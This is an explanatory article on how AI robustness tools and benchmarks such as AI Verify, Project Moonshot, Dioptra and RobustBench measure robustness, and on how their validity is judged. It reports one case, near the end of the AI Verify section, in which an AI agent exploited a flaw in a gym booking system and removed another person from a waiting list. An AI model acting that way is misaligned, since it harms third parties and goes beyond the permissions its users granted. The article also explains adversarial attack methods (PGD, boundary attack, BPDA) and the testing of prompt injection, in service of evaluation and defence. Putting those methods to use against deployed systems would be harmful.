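# Tools that measure and improve the robustness of AI systems, and how they are validated

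## What robustness means and how a test of it can be validated

In artificial intelligence, robustness is a system's ability to maintain specified acceptable behaviour when its inputs or operating conditions change. Software that reads road signs from a car's camera is robust to fog if it still reads them correctly in fog. A spam filter is robust to attack if spammers cannot get past it by respelling a few words. An ordinary accuracy figure comes from clean data similar to the system's training data, so it does not measure either kind of robustness. Governments, standards bodies and test organisations have therefore built toolkits, benchmarks and test programmes to measure robustness separately, and regulators, hospitals and car buyers use the results. They all want to know whether a system that does well in the test also performs well in ordinary use.

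Researchers have not settled on one meaning of robustness. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey of the technical literature, calls the notion "ill-defined" and finds that different branches of machine learning approach it differently. Official definitions also leave a lot open. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses one from an international standard in its voluntary risk framework. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) defines robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances", but the definition does not specify which circumstances or how much performance the system may lose. NIST does distinguish robustness from reliability, which for engineers means running without failure for a given time under given conditions, and from resilience, the ability to return to normal after something goes wrong.

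### What a robustness claim has to state

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) defines a robustness claim as a statement that specifies a system, the behaviour it must maintain, the conditions under which it must do so, and the criterion for passing. Without these details, nobody can test the claim that a system is robust.

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to a category such as "stop sign". A proper robustness claim about one might be that version 3.1 classifies at least 90% of the test images correctly after software has added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. (Gaussian noise brightens or darkens each pixel at random, usually by a little and occasionally by a lot.) The claim must state the severity of the noise, because otherwise a tester could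 make any classifier pass by choosing noise too faint to matter. It must also state the pass criterion, because the same scores can pass under one sensible criterion and fail under another. If the classifier scores 95% on clean images and 91% on noisy ones, it meets the 90% criterion but fails one that allows a loss of at most three percentage points. Passing the noise test also gives no grounds to expect 91% accuracy in fog.

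Corruptions, such as noise and fog, are unintended changes to an input, which testers usually imitate with software. They are a form of distribution shift, which is any difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the data it receives in use. Shift also occurs when a hospital buys a new scanner or a carmaker starts selling in a country with different road signs. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, to make a model err.

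Let *f* be the classifier, *x* an image, *y* its correct label and *δ* a change to the image. A corruption test estimates how often *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *y* for a randomly chosen *δ*, while an attack test checks whether any permitted *δ* makes *f*(*x* + *δ*) differ from *y*. A classifier that labels an image correctly under 9,999 of 10,000 random changes can still fail the attack test, because an attacker can search for the one change that fools it. An attack test therefore needs a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about what the attacker knows and can do. For example, the threat model specifies whether the attacker can read the model's internal parameters or only see its outputs, and how much they may change each pixel.

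It also matters whether the claim is about a model or a whole system. If the car carries a map of speed limits, it can still get the right limit when the classifier misreads a sign. But a classifier that passed every test may fail on the road because an update elsewhere in the car changed how the software shrinks camera images before the classifier receives them.

### Three ways of measuring it

One way to test robustness is to run the system on changed data and count the errors. Testers alter existing inputs with software or collect new ones from another place or time. The result is an estimate with a margin of error. If the sign classifier gets 910 of 1,000 noisy images right, the usual 95% interval runs from about 89.2% to 92.8%, which includes the 90% criterion. With 10,000 images and the same 91% accuracy, the interval narrows to about 90.4% to 91.6%, so the classifier passes.

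Testers measure robustness against an attacker by searching for the worst input. A program starts with an image that the model classifies correctly and adjusts the pixels step by step until the model misclassifies it or the program reaches its limit on attempts. The program often uses the model's gradients, which show which small change would increase the model's error fastest. Testers then report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the attack. A successful search proves that the model has a weakness, but a better search might find weaknesses that this one missed, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure.

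For some models and some kinds of change, software can prove that no change within a stated limit alters the output on a given input. Such a proof is called a certificate, and certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy. If a search breaks 40 out of 100 images and certificates cover another 45, true robust accuracy is between 45% and 60%, and 15 images remain undecided. Both bounds hold only for the changes that the threat model permits, and real attackers may make others.

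### Governance tools and what reviewers have found in them

Measurements like these reach officials and buyers through governance tools, which are the toolkits, benchmarks, test programmes, standards and legal procedures that people use to assess AI systems and control their risks. The World Privacy Forum, a nonprofit research group, examined the quality of such tools in *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023). It looked at more than 30 tools and related items, mostly from governments and multilateral bodies, and reviewed in depth the 18 that met its definition of a governance tool, which excludes statutes, regulations and common law. Seven of the 18 mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one measuring method that scholars had criticised as unsuitable. Kaye called these methods "faulty AI fixes" in an interview, *How To Assess AI Governance Tools* (Hendrix, 2024).

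The three methods were SHAP, LIME and the four-fifths rule. SHAP and LIME try to work out which features of an input led a model to its output, and critics doubt that they suit complex models. The four-fifths rule comes from US hiring guidelines of 1978, which count it as evidence of adverse impact if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. If an employer takes half the applicants from the most successful group, for example, the rule flags any group whose rate is under 40%. Programmers have since built this rule of thumb into fairness software used outside hiring and outside the United States.

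The 38% combines different kinds of cases. Chile's standard bidding terms are among the seven because they mention LIME as something a supplier could use, whereas Singapore's AI Verify is included partly because its software runs SHAP. More important for robustness, all three methods concern fairness or explainability. Kaye and Dixon reviewed the research literature only on those two subjects and did not examine how any of the 18 tools measures robustness. Their figure is a good reason to examine robustness tests, but it is not an estimate of how many are faulty.

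Later reviews suggest that few people check whether such tools work. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) covered 37 publications that discuss evaluations of these tools. Most evaluations examined whether developers find a tool usable, with much less attention to whether it changes how they build AI. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024) found plenty of tools for evaluating systems but far fewer for discovering harms or pressing for changes afterwards. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) still adds tools to its public *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, with new entries as late as August 2026, but the catalogue carries a disclaimer that neither the organisation nor its member countries have vetted or endorsed them.

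The closest evidence on robustness tools concerns the code that runs attacks. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) describe AttackBench, a framework for testing attack programs under the same conditions. They ran 102 attacks against nine image classifiers, with the same limit on queries for each attack. For each classifier, they plotted a curve of the lowest accuracy that any attack reached at each size of change to the image. They then scored each attack by how close it came to that curve, with 100% for a perfect match. APGD, one of the strongest attacks, scored 90.9% in the software library AdvLib but 26% in another library, ART, on the same set of images. Small details of the code, such as the number of restarts, often account for gaps like this. A tester who used the weaker version would find fewer failures and report the model as more robust. *AttackBench*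 (2024), the original paper on the framework, also lists library code that crashes partway through an attack, which is probably less dangerous because a tester notices a crash.

### Four levels of validation

Social scientists have a vocabulary for such faults because they too measure properties that nobody can observe directly. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) applied it to computing in *Measurement and Fairness*. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) lists seven kinds of validity from their scheme, along with the requirement that a repeated measurement give the same result. The parts that matter most for robustness tests fall into four levels: the test gives the same result when repeated, it measures what it is named after, it agrees with other tests, and its results predict field outcomes, meaning what happens when the system is in ordinary use.

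A test is repeatable if the same system gets about the same score when someone else runs the test or the same person runs it again later. The two copies of APGD fail this requirement. Repeatability is necessary but not enough to validate a test, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, because a benchmark can return the same score every time while covering too little of what it is supposed to measure.

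Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is named after. For example, a robustness test might score classifiers by their accuracy on noisy images. If one classifier falls from 95% on clean images to 80% on noisy ones, and another falls from 78% to 76%, the test ranks the first higher, although it lost fifteen points and the other lost two. The score is a fine measure of accuracy in noise, but as a measure of robustness it largely reflects how accurate each classifier was to begin with. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles on benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4% presented some evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% gave uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models, according to *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), which cites the review's figures.

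Agreement with other tests, or convergent validity, is easier to check because it requires only scores. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Benchmarks of the same ability, such as reasoning, mostly agreed. Safety benchmarks with the same label often did not. Within the groups for bias, refusing harmful requests and detecting unsafe content, many correlations were near zero or negative. A word like "bias" may cover several distinct properties, so Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the benchmarks are badly made. "Robustness" plausibly covers several properties too, since a model that copes with fog may not cope with an attacker.

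Tests can also agree because they were built or graded the same way, even if they don't measure the same thing. In the same data, tests that both used a language model as the judge were more likely to produce similar rankings than tests that covered the same subject. Two noise tests might likewise agree only because they use the same photographs and software.

Predictive validity is the degree to which test scores forecast later outcomes in real use, but researchers sometimes use "predictive" in a weaker sense. Zhu, for instance, asked how well scores on eleven benchmarks predict the score on a twelfth, using 96 configurations of recent language models. Benchmarks meant to imitate paid work did not form a separate group in a structural test. Yet a summary of the other scores along several dimensions predicted scores on these work benchmarks better than a single general index did, at least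 under the statistical methods that fitted best. Both are reasonable tests of validity, but they gave conflicting results, and neither measured outcomes outside a benchmark. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) observes that researchers rarely validate benchmarks against the deployment outcomes the scores supposedly represent.

Part of the trouble is practical, because someone has to record failures in use, know how much use there was, and have permission to investigate. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a law school whose licence for a generative AI product would have forbidden any "test or review" of it if last-minute negotiations had not removed the restriction.

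A test can meet a higher level without meeting a lower one. For example, the accuracy-in-noise score is a poor measure of robustness, but it may predict failures on a foggy road rather well, because those failures depend on how often the classifier errs, not on how far its accuracy has dropped from its clean score.

### Predicting rank and predicting level

A forecast of field outcomes can rank the systems correctly but be wrong about how often they fail, or the reverse. Five hypothetical systems illustrate both errors.

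| System | Fails in the test | Fails in use, case 1 | Fails in use, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| B | 2% | 20% | 5% |
| C | 3% | 30% | 3% |
| D | 4% | 40% | 1% |
| E | 5% | 50% | 4% |

In case 1 the test predicts rank perfectly. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other, is exactly 1, so a buyer who picks A gets the best system. But every system fails ten times as often in use as in the test. A regulator who admits any system with a test failure rate of 5% or less would admit all five, including one that fails half the time in use. Someone with good field records could correct the test failure rates by multiplying them by ten, but because that factor comes from the records, it may not hold for a sixth system or for next year's version of A.

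In case 2, the test gets the average failure rate right but the order of the systems wrong. The same five percentages occur in use but belong to different systems, so the average is 3% in both the test and the field. An insurer covering all five equally would set about the right premium. The test would be a bad guide for the buyer, though, because the rank correlation is 0, the system that came second in the test is the worst in use, and the one that came fourth is the best. The average is right only because the errors about single systems cancel out. A test that got each system's failure rate exactly right would also get the order right.

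A rank correlation cannot detect the fault in case 1. The comparisons by Desai and colleagues all use rankings, so two benchmarks that put the systems in the same order would count as agreeing perfectly even if their failure rates differed tenfold. A perfect ranking of only three systems is also weak evidence that the test predicts anything, because chance alone would produce the right order one time in six. With five systems, the probability falls to one in 120.

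## AI Verify, Singapore's testing toolkit

AI Verify is a free software toolkit with checklists, which companies use to test their AI systems and document how they manage those systems. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, developed it in consultation with companies including Google, Microsoft, DBS Bank and Singapore Airlines. The agency released a first version in May 2022 for an international pilot, which attracted interest from over 50 companies, according to IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)*. IMDA later set up the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary, to develop the tools with outside programmers. The code has been open source since June 2023.

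### What the toolkit covers and what a report certifies

The checklists cover 11 principles, including transparency, fairness, security and robustness. AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features* puts the number of testable criteria at 85. The foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* contains 106 checks, ten of them on robustness. The total may be higher because an update in May 2025 extended the framework to generative AI. Each check lists a process and the evidence for it. Under transparency, for instance, a company should write an in-house policy on what it tells consumers, and the evidence is the policy document. A completed checklist shows that the company has certain procedures and documents, but it does not measure how the model behaves.

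The technical tests measure the behaviour of models that use a table or an image to sort cases into categories or predict a number. They treat the model as a black box, meaning the software feeds it inputs and records the outputs without looking inside. The tests cover fairness, explainability and robustness.

A company decides what its report will contain before it runs anything. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *How It Works*, the user lays out the report page by page, and the layout determines which tests and checks the software needs. Companies that want to follow the framework can use ready-made templates, but a company can also design a report with no robustness page. The Foundation's notes on the code state that the toolkit does not define ethical standards or guarantee that a tested system is safe or free from risk or bias. The company or its customer must therefore decide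 whether the measurements in the report are good enough.

### The boundary attack

The Robustness Toolbox, one of the two robustness tools, runs a boundary attack. The attack needs only the model's decisions, so it works on a model whose parameters and gradients are secret. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Robustness Toolbox*, the program first adds a large amount of salt-and-pepper noise (random white or black pixels) so that the model misclassifies the image, then reduces the noise while keeping the error. The final image lies close to the boundary where the model's decision changes, which gives the attack its name.

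Wieland Brendel, Jonas Rauber and Matthias Bethge devised the attack. The usual version reduces the noise by trial and error. At each step, the program moves the altered image a little in a random direction, keeping it roughly the same distance from the original, and then moves it a little towards the original. If the model still gets the new image wrong, the program keeps that image. Otherwise, it tries another direction. The version in Foolbox, a widely used library of attacks, allows 5,000 such steps by default, according to the library's manual, *Decision-based attacks*.

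AI Verify's report includes a bar chart of the model's performance on the original and altered data. The software also records how many altered samples it produced and how many times it failed to produce one.

Suppose a bank runs this test on two loan models, each of which classifies 80 of the same 100 applicants correctly. For simplicity, the attack changes only the applicant's income. These hypothetical figures show how many applicants each model still classifies correctly when the attack may change income by a given amount.

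| Largest change in income allowed | Fragile model | Sturdy model |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 80 | 80 |
| 1% | 45 | 80 |
| 5% | 10 | 76 |
| 20% | 0 | 58 |
| No limit | 0 | 0 |

When changes are limited to 5%, robust accuracy is 10% for the fragile model and 76% for the sturdy one, so the bank can see which to buy. With no limit, accuracy drops from 80% to zero for both. The models differ in how large a change they can withstand, so a useful test must either limit the size of the change or report it.

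AI Verify's documentation lists no maximum change among the Robustness Toolbox's inputs, and its listed outputs include no measure of how much the attack altered each sample. The example commands on the AI Verify download page for version 2.2.1 have no setting for a maximum change either. If the code does stop at a fixed distance, someone reading a report can't tell what that distance is. The program has both the original and the altered sample, so it could easily print the distance between them.

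A large change can also make the model's new answer correct. If the attack cuts an applicant's income from $60,000 to $6,000, the model should refuse the loan, but a test that keeps the original label counts the refusal as an error. The same problem arises with an image so noisy that no person could read it.

The number of failed attempts doesn't show how robust the model is. Suppose the attack fails on 10 of the 80 applicants. Accuracy on the altered data is 10% if the software counts those ten as still correct, but zero if it leaves them out. The description of the output doesn't specify which it does. A failure may also mean either that the model is robust or that the search went badly.

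The loan example raises a further doubt, because the Foundation's pages are inconsistent about whether the boundary attack suits tables. The developer page states that the attack was made for images and recommends caution with tables because "this is not well-tested". But the feature page for version 2.0 lists the attack under tabular data. The worked example in AI Verify Foundation's *Robustness Tests* also uses a table, with credit data and a logistic regression model, and does not repeat the caution. It is unclear what salt-and-pepper noise would mean for a field such as marital status, which has no black or white values.

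For logistic regression, the smallest change that reverses a decision can be calculated exactly, without a search. Suppose a model approves an applicant when the score *w*·*x* + *b* is above zero, where *x* holds the applicant's data, *w* the weight of each item and *b* a constant. The smallest change, measured as straight-line distance, is then |*w*·*x* + *b*| / ‖*w*‖. With two items, weights of 3 and 4 and a score of 2, that is 2/5, or 0.4 in whatever units the data use. The Foundation could run its attack on such a model and compare the changes it finds with the exact answer, which would take little effort and test the attack on tabular data.

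When a model gets a weak result, the toolbox provides recommendations and text on how to interpret the result, but it does not repair the model. Developers can retrain the model on attacked examples, which is called adversarial training. Unless they know how much the attack changed the inputs, they may be unable to tell whether retraining helped. For example, retraining might double the change in income needed to fool the model, but an attack with no limit on that change would still reduce accuracy to zero.

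### Corrupted images

The other tool imitates accidents instead of attackers. The company uploads its own labelled images, and the software applies 19 kinds of corruption, which AI Verify Foundation's *Image Corruption Toolbox* sorts into four groups:

- three kinds of noise
- six kinds of blur, such as defocus and motion
- seven digital changes, including brightness, contrast and compression
- rain, fog and snow

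Each corruption has five severity levels, so a full run produces 95 accuracy figures besides the clean score, and the report plots them as lines. A road-sign classifier might score 95% on clean images and then 94%, 92%, 88%, 75% and 51% as the software thickens the fog. The line is much more informative than the boundary attack's pair of bars because it shows how much fog the classifier can handle.

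Testing on the company's own images makes the result more relevant to its product than a score on the fixed images of an academic benchmark such as ImageNet-C. But two companies' scores aren't comparable, because one company may have easier images. The severity levels are also software settings. To forecast accuracy on the road, a carmaker would need to know how many metres of visibility "level 3" fog corresponds to, which the documentation doesn't state, and how often its cars drive in such fog.

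Here too, the report can include a page of recommendations, but retraining is up to the developer. The obvious remedy is to add corrupted images to the training data. If the developer trains on the same 19 effects used in the test, the new score will probably overstate how much the model has improved in real weather, so it would be wise to keep a few corruptions out of training and judge the model on those.

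There appears to be no published comparison between either tool's scores and failures in ordinary use. In the nearest outside work, *Uncovering Areas for AI Governance Tools Refinement through Real-World Use Case Analysis*, Kaye (2025) compared how people apply governance tools from Canada, Chile and Singapore, and concluded that some shortcomings may stay hidden until somebody uses a tool in context. Her conclusion supports studying AI Verify in use, but it doesn't show whether a higher-scoring model will make fewer mistakes once a bank deploys it.

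### Project Moonshot and the Starter Kit

AI Verify's original tests suit models that output a category or a number rather than free text. For applications built on large language models, such as chatbots, the Foundation offers a separate open-source toolkit, Project Moonshot. It runs benchmarks made up of standard prompts and a method for grading the answers. In January 2026, it included a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons and Meta's test of prompt injection, an attack that uses text to make a model disregard its instructions. IMDA was still developing benchmarks on Singapore's law, general facts about the country and the content it considers undesirable.

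IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) gives voluntary guidance on how to use such tests. It covers five risks: hallucination and inaccuracy, bias in decision making, undesirable content, data leakage, and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. The last is the closest to what engineers usually mean by robustness. Testers try direct attacks, which a user types into the application, and indirect ones, which an attacker hides in material the application will read, such as a web page. The test for bias also involves robustness, because testers change one attribute of a person, such as sex, and check whether the decision changes when it shouldn't.

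A company first picks the risks that matter for its application and sets a threshold for each. It then tests the outputs of the whole application and, particularly where the results are poor, tests components such as the input and output filters. Suppose 30 of 100 texts containing hidden instructions make a customer-service bot misbehave. The developer can run the same 100 texts through the input filter alone. If the filter misses those 30, it needs work, but if it catches all 100, the fault is probably in how the application calls it. Testing components helps more with a weak result than AI Verify's standard recommendations do, because it indicates which part to fix.

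In the kit's tests for undesirable content and data leaks, testers also check whether the application still gives helpful answers. Otherwise, an application could pass by refusing every request.

IMDA argues that a medical diagnosis application needs more accuracy than one for general customer enquiries, so each organisation must set its own pass threshold. This is reasonable, but two companies can then both report meeting the baseline even if one allows five times as many errors as the other. The kit mainly covers testing before release, though it also recommends monitoring and retesting afterwards. No published study seems to have checked whether applications that met their thresholds later failed less often.

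### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

Much of the kit's practical advice comes from an exercise that IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation began in February 2025. The Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes how 17 organisations that had built or deployed generative AI applications worked with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of these 33 participants were based in Singapore, and the others came from eight other places, including Canada, France and the United States. Each application had to be live or on its way to release, and an outside firm had to test the whole application, not just its language model. The applications included an airport's chatbot, a hospital's tool for summarising medical reports and a bank's tool for writing emails to wealthy clients.

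Most of the organisations were interested in the risk of inaccuracy, a category in which the report includes lack of robustness. They seldom found a ready-made test for it. Testers used standard benchmarks for only five applications, simulated unusual cases for ten, and application-specific data for nine. Finding or generating suitable test data was a problem in 13 of the 17 cases.

Two of the tests show how differently people understand robustness. The test of Standard Chartered's email generator measured the cosine similarity between drafts that the application wrote from the same inputs. Software turns two drafts into lists of numbers, the vectors *a* and *b*, and computes *a*·*b* / (‖*a*‖‖*b*‖), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. This measures consistency, which clients may well care about, but the input never changes, and an application that made the same mistake in every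 draft would get an excellent score.

The testing firm Resaro did change the inputs, introducing missing values, errors, and numerical and logical mistakes into 100 ordinary queries to an anti-money-laundering assistant from the company Tookitaki. The accuracy measures included whether names, dates and amounts in the assistant's written account were present and correct. Bank records contain gaps and typing errors, so this test comes much closer to the conditions in which the assistant will be used.

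Most tests used a few hundred cases each, although two firms ran tens or hundreds of thousands. If an application passes 300 out of 300 cases, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1% (at 95% confidence), and this optimistically assumes that the test cases resemble real ones. At that rate, an application that answers 10,000 questions a day would fail about 100 times a day.

A guest article in the report, by a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI, underestimates how many prompts a tester needs to find rare failures. It gives a figure of about 10,000 prompts for 99.99% confidence of catching a failure that occurs in 0.01% of cases. The chance of seeing at least one such failure in 10,000 independent prompts is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. Reaching 99.99% takes roughly 92,000 prompts.

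The pilot's main findings are four pieces of advice:

- choose tests according to what matters in the particular application
- expect to create test data
- check intermediate steps as well as final answers
- use language models as graders only with care and with people checking them

The hospital's summariser is a good example of checking intermediate steps. The testers compared the facts that the application extracted from a patient's reports with an expert's version. They then ran those facts through the decision tree in the medical guideline to see which follow-up it implied. This meant they could tell whether a wrong recommendation came from a misread report or a misapplied guideline.

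The pilot could not show whether any of these tests predict how the applications perform in use. IMDA and the Foundation "sought no access to the actual results", and live production data was not an option. But 16 of the 17 applications were already live, some with a limited group of users, and 12 had a person checking or using the output. The report suggests tracking how often that person ignores or overrules the application. If the organisers had collected test scores in spring 2025 and overrule rates six months later, they would have had at least a rough measure of how well the tests predict performance.

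They also did not test whether two firms would reach the same result on the same system, although participants wanted standards that would ensure this. Two firms tested Changi Airport's chatbot, but one simulated travellers' unusual questions while the other attacked the chatbot, so their results would not show whether two firms doing the same job agree.

### Accredited testers and AI agents

The pilot continues as a standing programme, described in the OECD policy database entry *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). Singapore has also proposed an international standard, based on AI Verify and the Starter Kit, for benchmarking and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail). According to EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, the standard should make results easier to reproduce and compare.

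In October 2026 the AI Verify Foundation accredited its first five testing firms, including Resaro and PwC Singapore. It examines firms' technical skill, finances and track record, and accreditation lasts a year. According to the Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, a firm's assessment of a system covers an agreed set of risks at the time of the test. The assessment excludes later updates, differences in deployment and problems that arise from connections with other companies' systems. These are some of the most common sources of distribution shift, so a buyer needs other evidence to judge how the system will behave next year.

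On the day it named the five firms, IMDA launched a second starter kit for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) reports that testers examine which tools an agent used, what information it accessed and whether it kept to its permissions. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, gave the example of an agent whose user wanted a place in a gym class in Australia. The agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed somebody else from the waiting list. A test that checked only whether the user got a place could have passed that agent, but a log of its actions would show the problem.

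AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) lists four steps in the new kit, the last of which is continuous monitoring and retesting. Companies that follow it would have both test results and records of what their agents did afterwards, data that the 2025 pilot lacked. The published outline does not commit them to sharing either.

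## Dioptra and RobustBench, which test image classifiers by attack

AI Verify's boundary attack continues until the model makes a mistake, and the documentation lists no record of how much the input had to change. Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers usually fix the largest permitted change in advance instead, search for the most harmful change within that limit, and report how many images the model still classifies correctly. Because the limit is the same for every model, they can compare the scores. Dioptra, a free test platform from NIST, helps people run and record such experiments. RobustBench, a public leaderboard run by academic researchers, ranks classifiers by the results.

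### Dioptra and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

An experiment in Dioptra combines a dataset, a model, an attack and, optionally, a defence. In *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation*, Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues (2021) stress that researchers can easily replace any of these parts. For example, a tester can find out whether blurring images stops a certain attack by running the experiment with and without the blur, keeping everything else the same.

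Ten attacks, ten defences, five model designs and four datasets make 2,000 possible experiments. NIST's *Motivation* calls this rapid growth in combinations a "combinatorial explosion" and gives it as a main reason for building Dioptra. The attacks may alter the input (evasion), alter the training data (poisoning) or try to extract private details of the model or its data. Dioptra began with image classifiers, but testers could adapt it to other systems such as speech recognition, according to SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing*.

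PyPI's *recent updates for dioptra-platform* (2026) lists version 1.1.0, from 19 February 2026, as the latest release. According to NIST's *Dioptra*, the software automatically saves a snapshot of what went into each experiment, so that others can repeat it, and keeps the full history of inputs. Users must log in, but controls on what each can access are still to come. This could be a problem for an auditor who tests two rival companies' models on one installation.

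NIST's voluntary risk framework has four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. NIST built Dioptra to support Measure, in which an organisation uses tests and metrics to analyse and track its risks. A developer can use the platform while building a model, a buyer before paying for one, and an auditor afterwards. Users still have to choose the attacks and decide which results are acceptable.

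Many testers take their attacks from a ready-made library. One of the best known is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), an open-source collection of attacks and defences that began at IBM. Dioptra lets testers import Python packages like ART as plug-ins. In the AttackBench comparison, ART's copy of the APGD attack did far worse than AdvLib's. Dioptra's records would help a second tester see which copy the first one used and try the other, but if nobody tries the other, the platform will reproduce a score that is too high.

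### Searching for the worst small change

Let *L* be the model's loss, a number that rises as its output moves away from the correct label *y*. An attack on image *x* tries to solve

max *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), subject to ‖*δ*‖∞ ≤ *ε*

The expression ‖*δ*‖∞ means the largest change to any single value in the image, so the attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than *ε* (epsilon).

The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), although here it climbs, because the attacker wants the loss to rise. *AdaGAT* (2025) describes it as a refinement of an older attack that takes a single step. PGD takes many small steps of size *α*:

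*δ*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*δ*ₜ + *α* · sign(∇*L*))

The gradient ∇*L* shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every value moves by the same amount. The projection Π then pulls back any value that has moved more than *ε* from where it started.

For example, a linear model might have three inputs with weights 2, −1.5 and 0.5, and answer "yes" when its score is above zero. To lower a score of 0.6, the attacker reduces the first and third inputs and raises the second. Changing each by 0.05 lowers the score by 0.05 × (2 + 1.5 + 0.5), or 0.2, so successive steps take it from 0.6 to 0.4, 0.2, 0 and −0.2.

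When *ε* is 0.1, the projection stops the search after two steps, with the score at 0.2, and the answer doesn't change. When *ε* is 0.2, the search reaches a score of −0.2 and the answer flips. The threshold is 0.6/4, or 0.15. This calculation resembles the exact formula for logistic regression given for AI Verify, but the divisor is the sum of the weights' absolute values, because *ε* limits the change to each input separately instead of the straight-line distance.

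The same arithmetic shows why noise tests are a poor substitute for attacks. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Suppose a linear model spreads its total weight of 4 evenly over them. If a noise test moves every value up or down by 0.2 at random, most of the effects cancel out and the score typically shifts by about 0.014. An attacker who chooses the direction of each change can shift the score by 0.8.

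For a linear model, PGD finds the worst case because the gradient is the same everywhere. A neural network's gradient changes from point to point, so the search can get stuck on a minor peak and miss a higher one. Testers therefore restart it from several random points.

### Adversarial training and its price

The most successful defence is to train the model on attacked images. Adversarial training chooses the model's parameters *θ* to solve a min-max problem:

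min over *θ* of E[ max over ‖*δ*‖∞ ≤ *ε* of *L*(*f*_θ(*x* + *δ*), *y*) ]

Here E is the average over the training data. For each batch of images, the software first runs PGD to find harmful changes (the inner maximum) and then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images (the outer minimum). With ten search steps, each batch needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of one.

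RobustBench's main table uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories such as cats and trucks, and an *ε* of 8/255. This means the attacker can shift each colour value, which runs from 0 to 255, by up to eight levels, a change people rarely notice. An ordinarily trained network classifies 94.78% of the clean images correctly and none of the attacked ones. The best-known early model with adversarial training, from 2018, classifies 87.14% of the clean images and 44.04% of the attacked ones correctly. As of 2 April 2026, the top model's figures were 93.68% and 73.71%.

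Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained that leading model on 300 million synthetic images. Their paper, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, examines how robustness depends on model size, the amount of training data and the quality of synthetic images. An attacker can still defeat the model on more than a quarter of the test set. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench is only 42.66%.

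The loss of ordinary accuracy is harder to measure, because it depends on which ordinarily trained model is used for comparison. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models from RobustBench with ordinarily trained ones. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, the robust models were on average 12.0 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary model, which gets 99.5%. Some of that gap is due to differences in design, and against ordinary models of the same or a similar design, the average gap was 7.6 points. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, every comparison used the same design, and the average gap was 8.5 points.

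The current leader's accuracy on clean images is 5.8 points below that of the best ordinary model and 1.1 points below that of the ordinary network in RobustBench's own table. The 1.1-point gap understates the loss, because that network is much smaller and was trained without synthetic images. Developers can recover some accuracy by combining a robust network with an ordinary one. MixedNUTS, an entry built this way, reaches 95.19% on clean images, but its robust accuracy is four points below the leader's.

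### Defences that failed when others tested them

For years, research groups mostly tested their own defences with attacks they chose themselves. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner re-tested recently published defences and found that many had only made the gradients useless to an attack program, leaving the classifiers still easy to fool.

For example, suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Robust accuracy then looks as high as ordinary accuracy. But an attacker can make the search work again by leaving out the rounding when calculating the gradient and putting it back when checking the result, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If a defence adds random noise instead, the attacker can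 average the gradient over many runs.

Florian Tramèr and colleagues found in 2020 that many newer defences also failed, although their designers had tested them with adaptive attacks, which are adjusted to the defence being tested. Designers find it hard to attack their own defences well, because when an attack fails they have little reason to look for a better one. RobustBench still lists some of the failed defences, including two published at leading conferences in 2019 and 2020 that have robust accuracies of 0.28% and 0.26%.

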